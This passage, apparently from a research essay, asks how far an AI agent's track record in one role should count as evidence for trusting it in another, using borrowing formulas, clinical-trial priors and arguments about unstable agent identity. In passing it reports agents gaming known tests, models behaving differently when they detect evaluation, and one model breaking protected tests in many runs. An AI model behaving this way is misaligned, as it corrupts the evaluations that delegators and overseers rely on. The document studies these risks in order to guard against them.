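The company has the same shortage. If it refuses all transfer, it must judge Agent B on four successes in five database jobs, which give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate of about 28 to 99.5 percent. At 28 percent, Agent B would have only about a one-in-forty chance of getting at least four jobs right, and at 99.5 percent, it would have about the same chance of failing at least one. The company can't yet tell whether it would be hiring an administrator that fails one job in a hundred, which might be acceptable, or one that fails seven in ten, which certainly isn't.

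The company would need about 250 jobs to estimate a success rate near 80 percent to within five percentage points. After only five jobs, one more failure would lower Agent B's score from 0.71 to 0.625.

The comparison with Agent A also rests on a questionable assumption. The beta formula treats every success rate as equally likely for Agent A, which gives a probability of 5/7, or 71 percent, that Agent B is the better administrator. But few people who had seen Agent A get 190 of 200 code reviews right would think it as likely to fail at nine in ten database jobs as to succeed at nine in ten. Giving those reviews a weight of zero treats Agent A as a complete unknown, which is hard to justify when the two roles overlap.

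### How broad is a role?

So far the company has treated database administration as one role. But making backups, altering tables, speeding up slow queries and managing access are different tasks, and each changes with the size and type of the database. If all five of Agent B's jobs involved slow queries, a strict opponent of transfer should ask why they count toward its record on backups. The same question applies to agent β, whose 30 security audits may not have included any smart contracts.

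No two jobs are identical, so if every difference blocked transfer, no past result would count toward anything. A system of separate records therefore relies on transfer too. It gives results full weight within a role and none outside it, so someone has to decide where each role ends. Philosophers of probability call a general version of this difficulty the reference class problem. A job belongs to many classes, such as all database jobs, all backups and all backups of very large databases, and the success rate may differ in each.

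Drawing the line more narrowly makes the evidence more relevant but leaves less of it. Suppose an agent has done 40 database jobs, ten of each of four kinds, and gets about 80 percent right. The company wants to estimate its success rate at backups. It can use all 40 jobs, or only the ten backups. If $d$ is the difference between the true success rate at backups and the average across all four kinds, the expected squared errors are approximately

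$$\text{all 40 jobs: } d^2+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{40} \qquad\qquad \text{ten backups: } \frac{0.8\times0.2}{10}$$

The two are equal when $d$ is about 0.11, so the narrow record gives the better estimate only if backups differ from the average by more than 11 percentage points. With ten times as many jobs, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points. The best breadth for a role therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the work. A marketplace might sensibly begin with a few broad roles and divide them as records grow. Estimating $d$ takes a lot of data, so a delegator with records of only a few jobs has to choose the breadth largely by judgement.

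Narrow roles have other advantages. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegators to match agents more reliably to narrow tasks than to general requests, and want delegators to keep dividing a task until they can check the result of each part. The company could also separate roles by their consequences, for example by putting jobs that only read data in a different role from jobs that can delete it. This is sensible, but it would still put deleting a test table and deleting the customer list in the same role.

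### Starting without a record

Delegators who hire only agents with a record in the role create a cold-start problem, because new agents can't get the jobs they need to build one. In *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system that draws on payments between buyers and agents, a newly listed agent has no rating until at least one buyer connected to the delegator has used it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that having to establish a reputation can favour incumbents. Separate records make the problem worse because it recurs with every change of role, so Agent A would start at the database as a newcomer despite its 200 completed jobs.

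Supporters of separate records can reply that a newcomer doesn't need to rely on its reputation from another role if it can quickly provide direct evidence of its ability in the new one. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks and work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from live systems. This is much easier with software than with a human applicant. The company could copy its database and have Agent A do 50 trial jobs on the copy. If it got all 50 right, the 95 percent interval for its success rate on such jobs would run from about 93 to 100 percent, far narrower than Agent B's interval.

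The trial has to resemble the real work, though. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can become good at passing known tests without being competent, and they recommend generating new tasks. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, which Tomašev and colleagues report language models can do in controlled experiments. A copy of the database that no customers use might never produce the stalled command that causes trouble on the live system. Similarly, the ground tests of Ariane 5's equipment left out the new flight path.

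A supervised start avoids some of these problems by using real jobs. Agent A could propose each command and wait for a human administrator to approve it, and the company could relax the limits in stages as evidence accumulated. The main drawback is the time this takes the administrator. The company would also have to record the agent's failures carefully. If the administrator stops a command that would have deleted the wrong table, the company should count that as a failure by the agent, even if the job ends well.

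Collateral, by contrast, adds no direct evidence at the start. But an operator that knows its agent is good should be more willing to risk a deposit than one that expects it to fail, so a delegator can infer something from the offer. In *AgentValve* (2026), a proposed payment system for open AI markets, a new agent similarly pays a non-refundable fee, described as a market entry cost, to obtain its first link of trust. Either method favours operators with money, and a high price can keep out good newcomers along with bad ones. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of reputation in agent markets, raises the possibility that excessive collateral could defeat its own purpose by tying up so much money that honest work becomes unprofitable, though its model doesn't yet cover that case. For the database job, a deposit from Agent A's operator could cover some of the company's losses, but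 it would not restore deleted data.

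## Partial transfer: counting evidence from related roles at a discount

Under partial transfer, each of Agent A's 200 code reviews counts as some fraction of a database job. This is reasonable if the two roles draw on some of the same skills, but choosing the fraction is hard.

### The borrowing formula

Xia and Wang study platforms that send each incoming task to one of many agents. They divide work by skill, but their formula applies equally well to roles. To estimate how an agent would do in a target role, it takes a weighted average of the agent's success rates in all its roles. Each rate counts in proportion to the number of jobs behind it, multiplied by the borrowing weight between that role and the target:

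$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,n_j\,s_j}{\sum_j w_j\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of jobs the agent has done in role $j$, $s_j$ is its success rate there, and $w_j$ is the borrowing weight. The target role always has a weight of 1.

Setting every other role's weight to 0 gives a separate record, and setting it to 1 gives an overall score. A weight of 0.1 on code review makes ten code reviews count as much as one database job.

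Each pair of roles can have its own weight, so evidence from data engineering could count heavily toward trust in database administration, and evidence from translation not at all. Xia and Wang compare two ways of setting the weights. The fixed method puts related skills into groups in advance, then uses one weight within each group and 0 between groups. The adaptive method measures how strongly success in two skills correlates across agents and makes the weight proportional to that correlation, treating negative correlations as 0.

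### Trading noise for bias

Borrowing evidence from related roles has the same tradeoff as defining a role broadly. The extra results reduce the noise from lucky or unlucky jobs, but they bias the score if the agent's true success rate differs between the roles.

An agent with Agent B's mix of experience, five database jobs and 60 reviews, shows how the two effects compare. Let $d$ be the difference between its true success rates in the two roles, and let $w$ be the weight on a review. If both roles have about the variability of an 80 percent success rate, a standard calculation gives

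$$\text{expected squared error}\approx\underbrace{\frac{0.16\,(5+60w^2)}{(5+60w)^2}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{60w\,d}{5+60w}\right)^2}_{\text{bias}}$$

The square root of this is the typical error in the estimated database success rate, shown here in percentage points:

| True difference between the roles | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 | 9 | 7 |
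| 20 points | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| 40 points | 18 | 23 | 37 |

Without borrowing, the typical error is 18 points no matter how similar the roles are. It is this large because the estimate uses only five jobs. Full borrowing is best when the roles are nearly alike and very poor when they are not. A weight of 0.1 is best only in the middle row, but it is never the worst, so a small weight is attractive to a delegator who doesn't know how similar the roles are.

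### Borrowing in a simulation

Xia and Wang tested the formula on 12 simulated agents with four skills, arranged in two related pairs, and ran 500 trials for each setting. Because they had set every agent's true ability themselves, they could measure "regret", the gap in true ability between the best available agent for a skill and the chosen one, averaged over the skills. A regret of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that choosing the wrong agents lowers the delegator's success rate by about ten percentage points.

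Partial transfer helped most when the agents differed greatly and had only one result per skill. In that case, it reduced regret by about 40 percent, from 0.176 with separate records to 0.107. As results accumulated, the two methods converged, because each skill's own record became reliable enough to use alone. When the agents had similar abilities in every skill, an overall score was enough.

In another of Xia and Wang's comparisons, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered regret from 0.160 to 0.109, and higher weights lowered it almost no further. This may be because many agents are tied after a single result per skill, and even a little evidence from a related skill can break a tie. They also prefer a low weight for security, because an attacker can exploit borrowing by building up a record in an easy skill.

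When the supposedly related skills were uncorrelated, borrowing evidence between them at fixed weights left the delegator 0.018 worse off. The adaptive method avoided this loss because its weights shrank toward 0 along with the measured correlation.

A real platform would have to estimate that correlation, and a small pool of agents gives only a rough estimate. If success in two skills correlates at 0.79 across 14 agents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.93. An adaptive weight based on so few agents could easily be 50 percent too low or too high, but it is still better than one set without the data.

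### Fourteen agents on AppWorld

To see whether real agents differ enough for this to matter, Xia and Wang turned to AppWorld, a public benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with apps for things like payments, music and notes. A program checks the results. The data covered 14 agents, each of which had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated the main app in each task as the skill, which gave seven skills, and compared three ways of choosing an agent:

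| Choice of agent | Average score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The best agent varied by app. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, and two different agents built on GPT-4o were best at payments and music. But choosing by app gained only 0.041 over the best single agent. The last row is an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which agent will succeed at each task. Choosing by app achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over the best single agent. On a harder set of 380 tasks, it gained only 0.010, although the upper limit was 0.25 above the best single agent.

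The gain was larger, between 0.059 and 0.089, when Xia and Wang split the 168 tasks into three levels of difficulty and analysed each level separately. They attribute this to lower correlations between skills within each level (0.56 to 0.68) than in the full set (0.79) or the harder set (0.82). On this view, mixing easy and hard tasks had hidden some of the agents' specialisation.

Luck could also explain much of the pattern. The comparison uses the same results to choose the best agent for each app and to score that choice, so an agent that got lucky on one app is chosen for it and then scored on the same lucky results. Choosing by app can therefore never score worse than using one agent for all apps, even if the agents don't specialise. Luck matters more when there are fewer results, and the gains were largest where each agent had only 9 to 12 results per app, smaller with 24, and smallest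 with about 48. A fairer test would choose the agents on half the tasks and score them on the other half.

The AppWorld comparison also doesn't test partial transfer directly. It compares an overall ranking with separate ones, and with 24 results per app there is little need to borrow evidence from other apps. The evidence that borrowing improves the choice comes from the simulation. The AppWorld agents also ran on models from around 2024, and current agents might specialise more or less.

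Finally, an app is much narrower than a role. An agent that moves from payments to music still works for the same kind of user, in the same test environment, with similar consequences if it fails. Moving from reading code to altering a live database changes all three. Xia and Wang mention that trust could also depend on the agent's role, but leave this to future work.

### Agents A and B at a discount

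Applied to the company's two candidates, the formula gives an odd result. At a borrowing weight of 0.1, Agent A's 200 reviews count as 20 database jobs with 19 successes, and Agent B has its five real jobs plus the equivalent of six more:

$$\text{Agent A}=\frac{0.1\times190}{0.1\times200}=0.95\qquad\text{Agent B}=\frac{4+0.1\times51}{5+0.1\times60}=\frac{9.1}{11}\approx0.827$$

These figures, like the others for Agents A and B, are illustrative calculations, not results from Xia and Wang. Agent A scores clearly higher, but it would do so at any weight above 0. It has no database jobs, so the weight appears in both the top and bottom of its fraction and cancels out. Even at a weight of one in a million, Agent A scores 0.95, as if its reviews were direct evidence. The formula reduces the influence of borrowed results only when an agent also has direct results.

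The beta formula offers a simple repair, because its two imaginary results, one success and one failure, hold back a score that rests on weak evidence. The company only has to add the reviews to it as fractional results:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1+\text{database successes}+w\times\text{correct reviews}}{2+\text{database jobs}+w\times\text{reviews}}$$

At a weight of 0.1, this gives 20/22, or about 0.91, for Agent A and 10.1/13, or about 0.78, for Agent B. The ranking now depends on the weight. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how uncertain each score is:

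| Weight on each review | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.71 (0.16) |
| 0.01 | 0.725 (0.20) | 0.725 (0.15) |
| 0.05 | 0.875 (0.09) | 0.755 (0.13) |
| 0.1 | 0.91 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.11) |
| 1 | 0.95 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.04) |

The two agents tie at a weight of 0.01, when a hundred reviews count as one database job. The company should prefer Agent A at higher weights and Agent B at lower ones. The estimated probability that Agent A is the better administrator is about 86 percent at a weight of 0.1, compared with 29 percent at a weight of zero.

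At the tie, the company would give either agent a 72.5 percent chance of getting its next database job right. But the estimate for Agent B is more certain because most of it comes from database work. The chance that the agent's true success rate is below one half is about 15 percent for Agent A and 9 percent for Agent B. A company that mainly wants to avoid a terrible administrator would therefore choose Agent B. One that can run a cheap trial first might prefer Agent A, which is more likely to be excellent.

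So the choice of which agent to hire depends on the borrowing weight, which somebody has to measure because the company can't work it out from the two agents' records.

### When one role is harder than the other

The calculation assumes that the two roles are equally hard. If database work is harder than reviewing, the calculation overrates an agent that has only done reviewing. Xia and Wang's formula has the same problem because it also uses raw success rates.

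A marketplace that knew the average success rate in each role could correct for this by carrying over how far an agent is above or below average. For example, suppose the average agent gets 90 percent of reviews right but 70 percent of database jobs. Agent A is then 5 points above average as a reviewer and Agent B is 5 points below, but Agent B is 10 points above average in its five database jobs. If the two imaginary results are also set at the average, the agents now tie at a weight of about 0.04. The company would have to be four times as confident that reviews are relevant before it chose Agent A.

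### Why a fixed weight goes wrong for long records

A constant weight also doesn't limit how much an agent can gain from its old role. At a weight of 0.1, 20,000 reviews would count as 2,000 database jobs, and the estimate of Agent A's success rate as an administrator would appear almost exact. But extra reviews can't reduce the uncertainty about how far the two skills differ.

It is more realistic to start from the typical gap between an agent's success rates in the two roles. Call this gap $g$, measured as a standard deviation across agents, and assume for simplicity that the average agent does equally well in both roles. If the agent has done $n$ reviews with success rate $s$, they are worth approximately

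$$\text{equivalent database jobs}=\frac{n}{1+\dfrac{n\,g^2}{s(1-s)}}$$

With a typical gap of 10 percentage points, Agent A's 200 reviews are worth about 4.6 database jobs, and 20,000 reviews would be worth only 4.7. The weight on each review therefore has to fall as the record grows.

With this method, Agent A comes out ahead if the typical gap is less than about 11 percentage points, and Agent B if it is more. A gap is also easier to think about than a weight. An experienced engineer may have no opinion on whether a review is worth a hundredth or a tenth of a database job, but could sensibly judge whether agents' success rates in the two roles usually differ by 5 points or by 20. Records of agents that have done both kinds of work would give a better estimate than the engineer's judgment.

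### Estimating the weight from people and models with several records

Online labour markets have this problem with human freelancers, because an employer hiring someone to write software or translate a manual may have to decide how much their good ratings for designing websites matter. *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, 2016) presents statistical models that predict how satisfied an employer would be. The models assume that each worker has a separate, hidden level of quality in each category of work. They estimate it from the worker's own ratings by category and from the ratings of other workers with similar histories, so the ratings of workers who have already changed categories help predict how others will do when they change.

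Kokkodis and Ipeirotis tested the models on more than a million completed tasks from oDesk, a large freelancing site. The models' predictions were up to 25 percent more accurate than baselines that used existing feedback scores. They also beat collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method that infers missing ratings from similar users. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis conclude that a site should show different scores for the same worker, depending on where the worker earned the ratings and which job is on offer.

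This is good evidence, with some limits, that partial transfer can work in a real market. The 25 percent is the best result among several models, and the models predict employers' feedback, which can differ from the quality of the work. A later article by Kokkodis, *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work*, describes ratings on such sites as overly positive. If nearly every worker has five stars, no choice of weight will do much to distinguish them. The article also criticizes ordinary reputation systems for assuming that a worker's quality stays constant, which would be an even worse assumption for an agent whose operator can replace its model overnight.

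For language models, Xie and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalize departures from the general ranking, and therefore how much evidence to share between exam subjects. This method hides one fifth of the data at a time and checks which setting best predicts the hidden part. It selected a value between no sharing and complete sharing.

Rankings in physics and several branches of mathematics differed from the general ranking in similar ways. Roles for agents may form clusters like this too. If so, a marketplace could share evidence freely within a cluster and cautiously between clusters, without having to estimate from scratch how well evidence transfers between every pair of roles. But multiple-choice exams can't show which clusters exist in practical work, such as whether reviewing code and running databases belong to the same one.

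### TrustFlow: similarity of topic in place of measured transfer

A platform with little data on agents that have worked in both roles could use how similar the work looks to decide how much evidence to borrow from one role for the other. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes such a system. It represents the text of each interaction as an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, and texts on similar topics get similar lists. Each agent's reputation is also a list of 384 numbers.

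When one agent calls on another, the system passes some of the first agent's reputation to the second, depending on how well the task's topic matches the first agent's expertise. In one version, it passes only the part of the reputation that matches the topic. An agent that respected medical agents use for medical questions therefore gains a strong reputation in medicine and little in law. To find an agent, a delegator writes a request, and the system compares the request's embedding with every agent's reputation. This avoids the need for sharp lines between roles, which helps with an agent that does medical statistics and belongs partly to medicine and partly to data science.

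Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields. Up to 98 percent of its top five suggestions were relevant when many interactions connected the agents, and up to 78 percent when few did. These figures measure how well the system finds agents in the right field, which is easier than predicting whether they will succeed.

Similar wording is also a doubtful substitute for measured transfer. A review of a backup script and a request to run a backup share much of their vocabulary, so Agent A could gain a considerable reputation for running backups by reviewing scripts for them. Only results from both kinds of work can show whether good reviewers of backup scripts are also good at running backups.

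### How medical researchers discount old evidence

Medical statisticians have long used fractional counting to add results from earlier clinical trials to a new one. The best-known method is the power prior, which *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* credits to Ibrahim and Chen. This method takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data under each possible success rate, and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. When each result is either a success or a failure, this is the same as multiplying both counts by the power. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* also starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so its formula is the same one that gave Agent A 0.91, applied to patients instead of code reviews.

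Drug trials in children closely parallel the company's problem. They often have few patients, while much more evidence exists on adults, who may respond differently. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), allows researchers to borrow adult results if the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough. It gives the example of two drugs for type 2 diabetes, empagliflozin and linagliptin. The disease progresses differently in children, but reviewers judged the underlying biology similar enough to justify borrowing in supporting analyses.

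According to the guidance, researchers should justify both the evidence they borrow and how heavily they rely on it, and choosing the method before seeing the borrowed results can be an advantage. The same precaution would suit a company hiring agents. Otherwise, a manager who already prefers Agent A could pick a weight of 0.1, one who prefers Agent B could pick 0.001, and both could present their choice as a calculation.

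A researcher who can't justify a single weight can vary it and see where the decision changes. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* calls this a tipping point analysis and notes its precedent in drug regulation. For the company, the tipping point is a weight of 0.01 if the two roles are equally hard. Agent A wins at any higher weight, including 0.05 and 0.1, so the company only needs good reason to think that a hundred reviews count for more than one database job.

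### Letting new results overrule the old record

Another weakness of a fixed weight is that it stays the same when new results contradict the old record. If Agent A did five trial jobs on a copy of the database and failed three, a weight of 0.1 would still give it a score of (1 + 2 + 19)/(2 + 5 + 20), or about 0.81. Few administrators would accept that score for an agent that had just failed most of its trial jobs.

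Robust priors address this problem by allowing that the old evidence may be irrelevant. They mix two starting points, one based on the historical evidence and the other deliberately vague, as *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains. The weight on the vague starting point represents the probability that the old and new evidence conflict. New results then shift belief toward whichever starting point predicted them better.

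Suppose the company gives a 50 percent probability to Agent A's reviews being fully relevant and 50 percent to their being no guide at all. Its starting score is halfway between 0.946 and 0.5, or about 0.72. The five trial jobs then change both the score and the probability that the reviews are relevant:

| Trial jobs done correctly | Probability that the reviews are relevant | Agent A's new score |
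|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 82% | 0.93 |
| 2 of 5 | 1% | 0.43 |

After three failures, the company almost entirely disregards the 200 reviews, because an agent with a success rate near 95 percent would very rarely perform that badly. After five successes, it relies on the reviews more than before. A careful employer treats references the same way, giving them a lot of weight until the new employee's own work contradicts them.

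Other methods estimate the weight itself. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes a modified power prior that treats the weight as unknown and estimates it from how well the old and new data agree. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, wants the FDA's final guidance to recommend simulating how such methods behave as the conflict between old and new data grows. He also warns that the effective sample size, the number of patients a prior counts as, doesn't measure how much bias a prior centered on the wrong value can cause. Similarly, the company may know that Agent A's reviews count as 20 database jobs and still not know whether 0.95 is close to the right success rate.

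All of these methods still require judgement. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes that the weight in a robust prior depends on the investigators' confidence that the old data are relevant. It also cites Cuffe's finding that if researchers insist on limiting false positives when old and new data might conflict, borrowing may not improve a trial's ability to detect an effective treatment and may even reduce it.

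A short trial can also miss a moderate mismatch. If Agent A got four of its five trial jobs right, the probability that its reviews are relevant would rise from 50 to 56 percent. But an agent that gets only 60 percent of database jobs right would get exactly four out of five about a quarter of the time.

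## No reliance on agent reputation: the argument from unstable identity

Every method so far assumes that the agent that earned the record is the agent that will do the next job. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) reject this assumption in *Dissociative Identity*. They argue that an AI agent's parts can change while its name stays the same, so a reputation attached to the name is a poor basis for trust, even in the role where the agent earned it. If they are right, the company should give little weight to Agent A's 200 reviews or Agent B's five database jobs, and should instead focus on limiting and monitoring whichever agent it uses.

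### What reputation needs from its subject

On this account, reputation is a feedback loop in which others judge what an agent does, and their judgements form a record that affects how much work it gets next. Strangers can learn about the agent from this record, and a bad record also serves as a punishment. An Uber driver with poor ratings may lose customers, and the company may remove a driver whose rating falls too low, so drivers have a reason to behave well before that happens.

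Drawing on biology, economics and computer science, Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for the loop to work:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply to it |
| Behavioural continuity | Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour |
| Repetition | The same parties deal with each other again |
| Memory | Both the rated party and the community remember what happened |
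| Observability | Others can see its behaviour or get reliable reports of it |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts it and changes what it does |
| Costly identity | It can't cheaply start again under a new name |
| Social learning | Others see the consequences and adjust their own behaviour |

People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one lasting body that can suffer and is hard to duplicate. The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't even have a shared body.

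### Four features of agents

The argument rests on four features of agents, not on the comparison with a human disorder. The first is that an agent's parts are replaceable. An operator can change its model, instructions, tools or memory one at a time, like the planks in the Ship of Theseus puzzle. Registries such as ERC-8004 tie ratings to an agent's identifier, so the ratings remain when the operator changes what runs behind it.

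An agent's persona is also easy to change, because much of it comes from text. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that lost their assigned persona on the second turn, once their standing instructions no longer stated it. They went back to introducing themselves as Claude, and even 15 turns of earlier conversation did not preserve it. The study covers only one model family and one deployment.

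An AI agent's memory can be separated from its model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they stay fixed while the agent works. Anything the agent learns on the job goes into its current context or an external store, and the operator can edit or wipe either. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets.

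Because agents are easy to copy, an operator can delete one with a bad record and start an identical one under a new name within seconds. The threat of exclusion therefore does little to deter misconduct.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a reputation score describes a label and not the behaviour behind it. They consider a high score harmful because it encourages people to delegate riskier work. As empirical evidence, they cite Perrier and Bennett's *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), where agents scored 0.0 for identifiability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tests infer identity from outputs such as answers to queries, and what models write about themselves is a poor guide to what they do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-reported personality traits with their behaviour in recorded work and found correlations averaging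 only 0.11 in absolute value.

### What stays the same when Agent A changes role

An agent's *configuration* is the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions with which it runs. Moving Agent A from reviewing to database work changes much of it, even if the operator never updates the model:

| Part | After the move | What it could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | General ability and some working habits |
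| Instructions | Mostly new | Any general rules that apply to both jobs, such as reporting mistakes |
| Tools | New | Little, apart from skill with any shared tools |
| Memory | Kept or wiped, as the operator chooses | Knowledge of the company's code and data |
| Permissions | Much wider | Evidence that it respected narrower limits, if anyone recorded this |
| Operator | Same | Standards of testing, maintenance and honesty |

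The study by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of what the model itself might carry over. They analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models and measured 318 features of how agents act and write, such as how often they state a plan. After they removed the average effects of the task and the surrounding software, 118 features were stable within a kind of task and consistent across kinds, and 79 of these also distinguished one model from another.

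The threshold was fairly low, since a feature passed if its average correlation between tasks was at least 0.3 and differences between models explained at least 10 percent of the remaining variation. Many of the features concern writing style, and of the six broader traits, only planning correlated positively with success, at 0.38. So Agent A's model probably carries habits from one task to another, but we can't tell from them whether it can restore a backup.

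Even the same model may behave differently in the two roles. A LessWrong post, *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, considers a model that is trained one way to write code and another way to critique it. If the model can tell the contexts apart, it could be useful to think of it as two agents. The company has a similar problem, since Agent A's record consists of critiques, while a database administrator has to write and run commands.

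### How much a change of configuration matters

Hu and colleagues show that an agent's parts can change while its name stays the same. The more those changes affect its behaviour, the less reliable its record becomes as a guide to its future behaviour, and researchers have now measured these effects in several ways.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same persona, memory and rules, so that only the model changed. They tested each model in scenarios from 12 regulated fields, and most scenarios included pressure to break a policy. After a final challenge to its decision, Gemma complied in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and GLM in 93.8 percent. Compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and 0.7 between DeepSeek and GLM. The smallest difference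 was within the variation between repeated runs of one model, and the confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference only narrowly excluded zero.

The 3.3-point change more than doubles the rate of violations, from 2.9 to 6.2 percent. Every model's statements before every run expressed a strong commitment to the rules, so a delegator could not have discovered the difference by asking. Adding the persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models, so the same instructions can affect some agents much more than others.

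Changes to the product around a model can also be hard to detect. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction limiting the length of replies. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before broader tests showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation. Anthropic began investigating in early March and fixed the last problem on 20 April. A customer's success rate for those weeks would have combined results from several configurations, all called Claude Code.

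A provider can also replace the model behind a name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The largest measured effects come from the harness, the software that decides what a model sees, runs its tools and handles errors. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68 to 34 percent when researchers moved it from a coding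 harness to a general-purpose one.

Other studies find much smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two of three models did almost equally well in all three harnesses, while the third did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of them. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32 percent of the variance in success, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. If about half of all attempts succeed, those shares correspond to typical differences of roughly 28 percentage points between tasks, 8 between models and 3 between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, although the amount of text processed per solved task varied up to 40-fold.

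The choice of examples probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues are arguing for a position and collected striking cases, including one where a general harness replaced a specialised one. Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a new harness could change a model's score on a 15-task benchmark by 0.267. That is a difference of four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about two.

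A harness can also affect how an agent fails. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), changing the harness left the overall verdict the same in 67 to 90 percent of task sequences. But GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 26 percent of sequences in the simplest harness and in 36 to 62 percent in the others. A record that counted only successes could fail to show this difference.

These results suggest that switching between good coding harnesses often changes an agent's success rate by a few points, while a bad match between model and harness can halve it.

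### Predicting behaviour without deterring misconduct

An engineer who has tested a thousand bearings can predict how often others from the same production line will crack, even though a bearing can't respond to its reputation. Prediction requires a stable subject, continuity in its behaviour, observable results and someone to record them. Repetition, sensitivity to sanctions and social learning matter for deterrence, and most of the case for costly identities also concerns deterrence. An agent's inability to suffer is therefore no reason to ignore its success rate. But the engineer has to test again if the manufacturer changes the steel, and an agent may likewise need new tests after it changes.

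Hu and colleagues partly anticipate it. They consider moral trust in an agent impossible, but say only that configuration changes make its statistical record less predictive. They go further when they call its score "systematically misleading", because a model may behave well under evaluation and badly once someone relies on it. That worry is serious for rare, high-stakes misconduct, but less convincing for ordinary errors, which the company can count during real jobs. It also applies to their own proposal to re-evaluate agents after every change, since a model could behave well during that evaluation too.

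Whether sanctions can deter an agent is more contested. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent with fixed weights carries no fear of punishment from one session to the next. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that fear is unnecessary, because a competent agent that pursues goals will avoid an action if it learns that a sanction would obstruct those goals. But the sanction has to reach the right agent. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty. The same problem arises when an old version's misconduct lowers the rating of its replacement.

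A delegator can avoid much of this dispute by directing sanctions at the operator. In the economic model of *Tempting the Agent*, a reputation discourages misconduct when

$$\text{future business lost}+\text{cost of recovery}+\text{penalty} \;>\; \text{one-time gain from misconduct}$$

An operator can make this comparison even if its agent can't. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, restored the higher reasoning setting after customers complained.

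Hu and colleagues accept that this works where an agent has an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the humans who are nominally responsible will have little control, and to fail completely for agents that have no owner. Arbel and colleagues also doubt that holding owners liable is enough, because owners can't foresee or supervise every decision. The company can at least refuse to hire an agent whose operator it can't identify.

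### Which entity the record should describe

Attaching a reputation to a fixed configuration answers much of the objection that an agent's parts can be replaced. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far rankings on nine agent benchmarks reflect lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. An agent's results can therefore be good evidence of how the same combination will perform, at least on similar tasks.

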